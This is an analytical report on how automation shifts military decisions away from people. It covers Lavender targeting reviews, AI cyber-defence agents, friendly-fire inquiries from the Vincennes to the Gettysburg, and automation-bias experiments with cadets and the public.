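For a later investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems. They said that vetting a suggestion from Lavender or from Gospel, which finds sites such as tunnels and rocket launchers, took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war, the military began requiring only one piece of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, instead of two. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming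 the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the Post in concluding that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. The Post's reporting supports the second point better than the first. It contradicts the idea that every review took 20 seconds, but its account of the male-only check makes such short reviews plausible for some officers at some times.

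Staff shortages probably do not explain the shortest reviews. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre, and an Israeli historian estimated that the military hit two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. If 100 soldiers were on duty at once and all of them vetted targets, each had an average of 50 minutes per target. If only a third vetted targets, each had about 17 minutes. Some teams may have been much busier than the average, but these rough figures suggest that commanders could have insisted on reviews longer than 20 seconds.

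Some of the judgement therefore moved to senior commanders as well as to software. Their decision to halve the required evidence affected thousands of later decisions, and reviewing officers who followed the new rule had less to decide. Senior commanders also lost information, because their reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. As a result, they could not apply extra scrutiny to the algorithm's suggestions.

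### Defending military networks against AI agents

Cyberattacks are a clearer case of an opponent's AI outpacing people. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by July 2026 researchers had found attackers using AI to identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. Suppose an AI agent breaks into one military computer, and every infected computer infects another every four minutes. If an analyst takes 20 minutes to confirm the first alert, 32 computers will be infected by then. Software that disconnected the first computer within seconds would contain the attack.

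American officers cite this threat. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, said in April that AI developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived, and that the Army would be further behind than it believed if it used AI only to help its human staff. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, describing the ways an adversary could use cyber agents as "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity". These statements are stronger evidence of pressure to automate than most of what officials have said about air defence.

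There are other reasons to automate, however. Stanton also complained about decades of neglected maintenance, which would leave networks open to human hackers too. Hermann, a speaker quoted by MeriTalk, wants AI to handle routine detection and response so that defenders can concentrate on harder attacks. He expects to need at least as many people as before.

Automation has gone furthest in detection. According to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, a prototype of one Army tool detected 87 per cent of malicious activity, and a year-long pilot was to follow. Another project found hidden enemy communications in minutes, whereas traditional analysis would have taken days.

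The detection rate alone does not show whether a tool is good enough to act without approval. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A tool that catches 87 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless events will raise about 1,000 false alarms. If it disconnected a computer after every alarm, more than nine in ten disconnections would be mistakes. Some could interrupt supplies or communications during an operation, though people can reverse a disconnection, unlike an interceptor's strike on an airliner.

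The Army's Project Griffin aims to build AI agents that take in data from network sensors and automatically carry out defensive actions, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). An Army official warned that the agents might have weaknesses an enemy could attack. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that, as of October, an Army task force had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made up of agents. Both are plans, and neither shows that agents now disconnect military computers without approval.

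In August, Eubank said that people were responsible for all risk and that his command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", DefenseScoop reported. This suggests that agents may search and analyse, while a person answers for any action that could do damage. It is unclear from his statement whether that person approves each disconnection or approves a rule beforehand. By mid-October, the command was still constantly refining its oversight of AI, Eubank said, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026).

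Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command, which also conducts attacks, has ruled out fully autonomous deployment while it tests different levels of oversight. The article also discusses models trained to hack other countries, so the limit may not apply to software that only isolates or repairs American computers.

Patching, which means changing software to remove a flaw, may become automatic sooner. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that companies were trying to make agents patch software automatically and that he expected the practice to spread across government, Defense One (2026) reported. A bad patch can break a working program, so people may still want to test patches first.

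Very little is public about how fast these defences respond. The Army's figures cover detection and analysis, but not the time it takes to isolate a computer after an alert. They come from American commands, so they do not show what NATO or allied forces have automated.

### Records that would measure transfer

A military could measure transfer from records that its software could keep automatically. The simplest is the time between a recommendation appearing on screen and a person's response. The average of these times would not be enough. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 90 targets and 97 minutes on each of the other ten, the average is ten minutes, even though they have barely looked at most of the targets.

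Another useful measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. It is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the recommendations are. Suppose reviewers approve 95 of 100 recommendations. Good judgement would produce a high approval rate if 99 were correct, but if only 60 were correct, the reviewers approved at least 35 mistakes. Testers could check for such mistakes by mixing known false targets into the queue and counting the ones reviewers approve, much as researchers do in experiments on how people respond to machine advice.

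Neither measure covers what the software left out. Measuring that would require a log of which objects the software found but did not display, how it ranked the rest, and who set the thresholds. Independent analysts could then search a sample of the original video for what their colleagues had missed. For network defence, the equivalent records are the time from alert to isolation, the share of disconnections that nobody approved beforehand, and the number of disconnections that staff later reversed as false alarms.

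It is unclear whether any military publishes such records. Neither CSIS nor Kane and Chaudhry give override rates or review times for Maven, and Shabibi reports that the number of strikes it aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, even inside the programme, can say how many of its identifications during the Iran campaign were correct. Congress authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team for military AI, but by August the Pentagon had missed both deadlines. The record-keeping rule in the Senate's draft defence bill might not cover Maven, because Maven only recommends targets to people.

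## What accident investigations found about who decided

After a fatal mistake, investigators reconstruct the last minutes from computer logs, radio recordings and interviews. Their reports are the most detailed public evidence of what a system showed, what the crew believed and who gave the order to fire.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was confronting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), the Navy's inquiry found that Aegis supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. But the crew took it for an Iranian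 F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending as it approached the ship.

Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from these facts. P. W. Singer argued in *Wired for War* (2009) that the crew trusted the computer too much and nobody was willing to challenge it. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not seem to recognise the information.

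Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry gives little support to Singer. A crew that trusted Aegis too much would have repeated its altitude readings, but this crew reported the opposite. Kahn and colleagues are closer to the findings, but they credit Aegis with more than accurate data. Height and course don't identify an aircraft, so sailors had to interpret the readings. Fogarty found that the airliner was sending a civilian IFF code. One sailor reported a military code associated with F-14s, probably because he had left his equipment set to the range of the airport, where it picked up a different aircraft. Rogers then made the decision himself.

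Investigators blamed human error under stress. They also pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously interpret the evidence to match that expectation. The crew had reason to expect one because they were already in a fight, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier.

The computer may still have caused the crew to think the airliner was descending. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed how Aegis handled the track numbers. The Vincennes was following the airliner as track 4474, and a nearby ship, the Sides, had entered it as 4131. Aegis may have merged the two under the second number and assigned 4474 to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the altitude of the Navy plane,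 which was descending. Ding treats this as possible but unproven. Another explanation is that someone mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude.

### Patriot's two modes and the shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise any launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

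In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space, in a war where commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, says Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence what the computer does.

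When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to handle each step. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army was confident after the war. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

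On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was coming for them. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for such missiles, but the US Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training.

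Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had launchers kept on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. About a week after the F-16 incident, a Patriot unit reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the missile, and the jet's pilot died.

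This is the clearest case of transfer among these accidents, because nobody decided to shoot at the F/A-18. The officer ordered the crew to prepare, but a mode setting he had forgotten or never known about caused a launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considers that criticism hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

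A person can also approve a machine's mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and someone confirmed an engagement against a track the system had misidentified. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An operator who can't tell when a classification is likely to be wrong will approve the false ones along with the true ones, so the result is the same as in automatic mode but takes longer.

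Training before 2003 emphasised rote drills, which got crews certified for duty but did not teach them to question the computer. Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a senior specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Because the paper came before the accidents, it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. Still, Hawley reports no trial that compared well-trained crews with poorly trained ones. Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within seconds, so Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

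The Patriot crews' weakness supports the skill-loss claim only indirectly. Hawley attributes it to short training and to personnel practices that reassigned soldiers before they became proficient. The Army chose these practices, though a belief that automation needs less expertise may have encouraged them. After 2003 the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. It did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley reports that crews still make such errors when tests depart from the script.

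As an immediate remedy, the Air Force, which controls Patriot batteries in the field, forbade crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of use, although Iraq had no more missiles for it to intercept.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Patriot units had faced nine missile attacks, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties (individual flights). When real threats are that rare, many of the alarms a crew sees can be false, even if the crew is well trained and the system has a low error rate, as in the earlier network example.

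If the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties, it will raise about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties. If it also detects all nine real missiles, nearly a third of its 13 alarms will be false.

| False alarm rate | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of alarms that are false, if all nine missiles are detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 41 | 82% |
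| 1 in 10,000 sorties | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 0.4 | 4% |

The true figures were in this range. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Ding counts three incidents in 12, or 25 per cent, because he includes the F-16, which Patriot never fired at. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The error rate for aircraft that flew near a Patriot battery must have been higher, because many sorties never came within range of one.

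A crew that knew these odds would be suspicious of each alarm, but the Army had taught its crews to react quickly and trust the system. Suppose a crew checked all 13 alarms in the example, recognised three of the four false ones as friendly aircraft, and wrongly dismissed one of the nine real missiles. Checking would save three aircraft but let one missile through, and whether that is a better outcome depends on what the missile hits.

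In a heavier attack, with 900 missiles and the same 41,000 sorties, four false alarms would be less than half a per cent of the total, and crews would have far less time to check each alarm. Using the same software in the same mode could therefore be sensible in that attack even if it were reckless in a lighter one. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that defending against a mass ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation.

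### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have nearly the same manual and automatic modes. The services differed in how they told people to use them.

| | Army with Patriot, before 2003 | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of fighting | Automatic engagement by default | Decisions by the crew, with automatic settings available |
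| Attitude to the system | Trust it and fire early | Expect parts of it to fail |
| Training | Rote drills | Continual practice, with responsibility on the watch team |
| Well-known mistake | Two aircraft shot down in 2003 | Iran Air 655 in 1988 |

The contrast supports the earlier point that an automatic mode does not determine who decides, but it is much weaker evidence about which approach is safer. Patriot batteries in Iraq operated among many friendly aircraft, while many Aegis ships operate on the open sea, and a handful of accidents with each system is too few to separate the effect of policy from that of location.

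Distrust of the equipment doesn't always lead to caution. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises getting other aircraft to look at the contact. If time is short and no correct reply comes, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed that advice could shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, even though people had made every decision.

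### Decisions made when the software was bought

Ding looks for the causes in how the military bought the software, years before these crews used it. He argues that the US military has followed a sequence known as a waterfall: officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it only near the end. By then, a bad design costs too much to change, so crews have to work with it.

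His main evidence about the Vincennes is that its display didn't show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier combat systems. He pressed for such an indicator in the mid-1970s, but his boss refused. During the battle in 1988, a sailor therefore had to subtract altitude readings taken at different times, in his head or on paper.

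Government auditors had also found the Navy's Aegis tests unrealistic because crews could work out roughly where a test threat would come from, when it would arrive and what type it would be. Their report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but they had finished their interviews in March, so hindsight could not have shaped what people told them. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153 pages of the Navy's own inquiry, and none to RCA, the Aegis manufacturer.

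Ding relies on the Defense Science Board's finding that Patriot's identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system performed poorly. The fault had appeared in training exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. Ding also cites an opposite failure from February 1991, when a Patriot system failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The cause was a timing error in the software that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

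Ding presents procurement as a rival to explanations that focus on crews and their organisations, but his evidence overlaps with Hawley's. Both criticise the same waterfall process, and Ding cites Hawley often. However, Hawley puts great weight on expertise, while Ding doubts that experienced operators could have done much when faulty IFF left them so little time and information. The Tornado case fits Ding's view better because the crew had only one minute to decide. The F/A-18 case fits Hawley's better because an officer who understood how his batteries were set could have avoided the launch, although a clearer display might also have prevented it.

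Ding's argument is weakest in its choice of cases. The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries used software developed through a waterfall process, but the same systems also used such software when they worked. He contrasts them with Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit whose engineers fixed a flight-planning program within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The repair was impressive, but planning flights for 17 days is a different task from identifying aircraft while under attack. Ding does show that specific, known faults stayed in service. If engineers had decided by the 1970s what a sailor could see in 1988, they had made part of the sailor's judgement long before anyone considered an automatic mode.

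### Ukraine International 752

Early on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. The unit used a Tor, one of the Russian missile systems in Bode and Watts's catalogue.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization explained the shootdown in its final report in March 2021. According to the report, the crew had moved the air defence system and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from a different direction. The operator judged it hostile and tried to notify his command centre, but his message did not get through. He then fired without the approval his orders required, and fired again about half a minute later.

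On this account, a person made the decision and broke the rules in doing so. He also believed a display that was wrong because someone had set it up incorrectly. Requiring a superior's approval gave no protection, since the crew could launch without it.

The account has an obvious weakness, because Iran was investigating its own armed forces and its civil investigators depended on them for information about the launch. A Canadian government team found no evidence of a planned attack and put much of the blame on senior Iranian officials, who had kept the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected American retaliation.

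### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, it fired at two of the carrier's jets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's finding that the cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it lacked a refuelling ship. Gettysburg also took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, and many members of its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return.

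The cruiser's IFF had also failed intermittently during the deployment. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. As the jets came back, a helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning plane overhead was faulty. A new watch team was taking over and, according to The Washington Times (2025), did not know that the IFF had malfunctioned.

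Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown". Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the team took the contacts for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The captain decided to engage. The two-man crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet, and the ship targeted a third without firing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer who could have ordered a cease-fire, did not do so for almost five minutes.

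Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that watch teams across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators also said the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. None of these accounts attributes the launches to an automatic mode.

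Technology still shaped what people believed. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for trusting the ship's information too much. A crew that assumes IFF is working will read the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of danger. That resembles automation bias, though the machine did not recommend firing. The Aviationist's article says that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the malfunctioning IFF it lists among the causes. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Ding published his argument about neglected software two months before the shootdown.

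The crew's lack of practice was a skill problem caused by a shortage of refuelling ships and weeks apart from the carrier, not by automation. More automation might have helped if it had warned the new watch that IFF was down. Automatic fire would have been at least as dangerous, because the computer would also have lacked the IFF replies.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean missile batteries on the ground. If an automated battery had destroyed the jets, the incident would have resembled the friendly-fire losses of 2003, and a commentary in New Lines Magazine presented it as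 a warning about AI systems.

Reports soon cast doubt on that explanation. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted fighter, had shot down all three. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported much the same from its own sources. A former Air Force pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. He found the incident perplexing because a pilot should first query the other aircraft's transponder, then look at the aircraft, and fire only if it shows hostile intent.

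It is still unknown what the Kuwaiti pilot saw and believed, or whether the F-15Es' IFF was on. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, which confirms how they were lost but doesn't explain why the mistake happened. No final findings appear to have been published by early December. If the reports are right, a person in a cockpit made the mistake, so the case is not evidence that automated defences take decisions away from people.

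An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). CENTCOM did not specify in its statement whether the other aircraft had a pilot, and a full investigation is under way.

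### Why accidents cannot show which mode is safer

Investigators study engagements that went wrong, so their reports can't give an error rate. Suppose a navy fires 1,000 times in automatic mode and 50 times with human approval, and each mode produces two friendly shootdowns. Judging by the four reports alone, the modes would look equally dangerous, although the error rate with human approval would be 20 times as high. If the firing counts were reversed, the reports would look the same, but automatic mode would have the higher error rate.

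Militaries rarely publish the number of successful engagements, let alone the mode used in each. In the Red Sea campaign, Houthi forces tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times between October 2023 and December 2024, according to Air Force Times. The Gettysburg shootdown stands out against that record, but nobody outside the Navy can tell how many of the successful defences relied on automatic identification or fire. Pilots in 2003 feared flying near Patriot because its radars so often locked on to them, yet most of these near misses never led to an inquiry.

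The reports also don't establish what a crew without automation would have done. A manual crew might have recognised the Tornado, or it might have run out of time and fired anyway. The Vincennes crew had good data and still misidentified the aircraft. Replaying recorded radar data from these accidents in a simulator could provide realistic cases for a trial like the one suggested earlier for drone raids. The replays would have to include real attacks, so that a crew couldn't succeed by never firing.

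## Experiments on how readily people follow wrong machine advice

An accident report covers one crew and one mistake, but in an experiment researchers can show hundreds of people the same case, decide beforehand when the machine's advice will be wrong, and count how many people follow it. The best-documented military experiments use simple tasks and short sessions. They give clear figures for how often people follow wrong advice, but only a rough idea of how a tired crew would behave on watch.

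### Nine thousand adults and ten aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

Participants practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten timed trials, five easier and five harder. They had either ten or seven seconds, and the pictures hid some of the features partly or completely. After each answer, a "team member" gave its own identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it.

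The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing them, and its advice was either right or wrong, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, the team could not be reached and the first answer stood. The experimenters assigned the conditions at random, so about half of the advice was wrong, even from advisers described as extensively tested.

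Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. To see who relied on AI most, Horowitz and Kahn scored each person from 0 to 1 on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimate that people at the bottom of the scale changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. On their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to check it.

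The curve does not fully support that conclusion because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who corrects a mistake after good advice raises the curve as much as someone who gives up a right answer after bad advice. Another result comes closer to supporting Horowitz and Kahn's conclusion. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

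The fall at the top of the scale is also less certain than it looks. Under the published coefficients, the 16 per cent figure applies to a perfect score of 1.0, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At 0.86 the same formula gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people who know nothing. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the sample included few experts.

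People also had good reason to take advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser who might know more. Sensibly, participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice less often (18 per cent of the time) than those who got them all wrong (more than 25 per cent).

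When the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested, participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst. They favoured the AI only when told the adviser was still in testing.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The researchers thought future officers might defer to machines because they expect to fight at high speed, or might be more careful because of their training.

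Automation bias was measured using only the five easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. A statistical model in the paper gives 8.3 per cent and 18.2 per cent. The two pairs of figures seem to describe the same mistakes, divided by different numbers of trials.

The lower pair of figures appears to include trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 702 people each did five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions gave AI advice, so about 1,560 trials should have included it. The paper lists 1,592. If half of those had wrong advice, the public made its 143 mistakes in about 796 trials, or 18 per cent. The model, which includes only trials with wrong advice, gives an almost identical estimate.

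Even the higher pair of figures understates how persuasive the advice was, because a participant who had already called a friendly aircraft hostile could not be misled by an AI that agreed. The last row of the table therefore estimates how often people gave up a right answer, assuming they were right at first as often as in practice (77 per cent of the time for cadets and 52 per cent for the public).

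| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Times people followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if half the advice was wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimate) | 35% | 10% |

A commander would probably care most about the last row, which estimates how often the machine's answer prevails when the operator is right and the machine is wrong. This happened about one time in ten with cadets and one time in three with the public. The true figures could be somewhat different because practice had no time limit, and the cadets' figure rests on only 20 mistakes.

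### Why 45 per cent of trials count as aversion

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. These rates don't measure how often people rejected good advice, because the paper counts any failure to follow correct advice as aversion and defines following advice as changing one's answer to match it. By that definition, a trial counts as aversion when a cadet correctly answers "friendly", gets the same answer from the AI and keeps it.

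The paper's count of aversion appears to include cadets who were right at first and had nothing to correct. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, or about 258, then the paper counts 229 of those, or 89 per cent, as aversion. That is far too many to consist only of cadets who had made a mistake and refused to correct it. If cadets were right at first 77 per cent of the time, they had nothing to correct in about 199 of the 258 trials. They were wrong at first in the other 59 or so, and ignored good advice in about 30 of those, or half.

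By the same calculation, members of the public needed correcting in about 382 trials and ignored the correction in about 304 of them, or 80 per cent. These estimates are rough, and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change them. But they suggest that the cadets may have been better at both accepting good advice and refusing bad advice, a difference that the paper's nearly equal percentages would not show.

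The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but still reports that aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups. That comparison means little if most of the participants counted as averse agreed with the machine.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, explains that how often people agree with an AI does not show whether they were right beforehand or how its advice affected them. A cleaner measure would count only trials in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. In those trials, people rely on the AI too much if they switch to a wrong answer and too little if they keep a wrong one.

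### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that the cadets did better because their education covers both military decision-making and work with AI, but say they cannot prove this. After they adjusted for background in AI, attitudes to it, practice scores, age and sex, the difference remained, and the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61 per cent lower than the public's.

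The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response would normally be reasonable, but in this experiment the description was worthless because half the advice was wrong either way. In service, an operator who relies on a test certificate needs to know whether the system was tested in conditions like the present ones.

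Several other explanations are possible. The course director invited 529 cadets, and the 236 who volunteered earned a tiny bonus towards their course mark. The public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI tools. The gap in practice scores may reflect effort as well as skill. Adjusting for those scores helps, but scores based on five aircraft measure ability only crudely.

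Knowledge of AI seems a weak explanation for why the cadets were harder to persuade than the public. Their average score for background in AI was 0.41. According to the formula from the nine-country experiment, reliance on AI peaks at a score of about 0.42, so the cadets should have been especially easy to persuade. The comparison is inexact because the two studies weight the parts of the score a little differently. If West Point training helped the cadets, it may have done so by teaching them to study the picture carefully.

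It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is specific to machines. Neither the cadets nor the matched members of the public changed their answers significantly more often in response to the AI than to the human analyst. An officer might therefore defer to software about as much as to the analyst it replaced.

An experiment could test training directly by randomly assigning some people to a course in which the AI sometimes fails, then comparing them with people who had not taken it. The final test would need plenty of correct advice, because otherwise a course that taught people to reject all advice would look like a success. The experiment should also include a group that receives only a short introduction to AI, since this could make people rely on AI more if the rise in Horowitz and Kahn's curve is causal. But the curve compares different people at one time, so it does not show how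 a person's reliance changes as they learn more.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. She thinks militaries are well placed to do better because they control their people's training and procedures. Her example of good procedure is the F/A-18 flight manual, which tells pilots to stay out of the loop and watch closely during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because correcting the computer by hand makes a crash more likely. Training against automation bias therefore has to teach people which machine to trust at which task, rather than a general suspicion of machines.

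### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Experienced soldiers working with a realistic system may behave differently from cadets looking at pictures. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) includes the abstract of a study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

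This finding seems to conflict with the accounts of officers who approved Lavender's suggestions in seconds, but both could be accurate. Those officers worked in wartime under commanders who had lowered the standard of evidence. In an experiment nobody is waiting for the next target, so a person who rejects a recommendation there might approve it on a night shift with a long queue.

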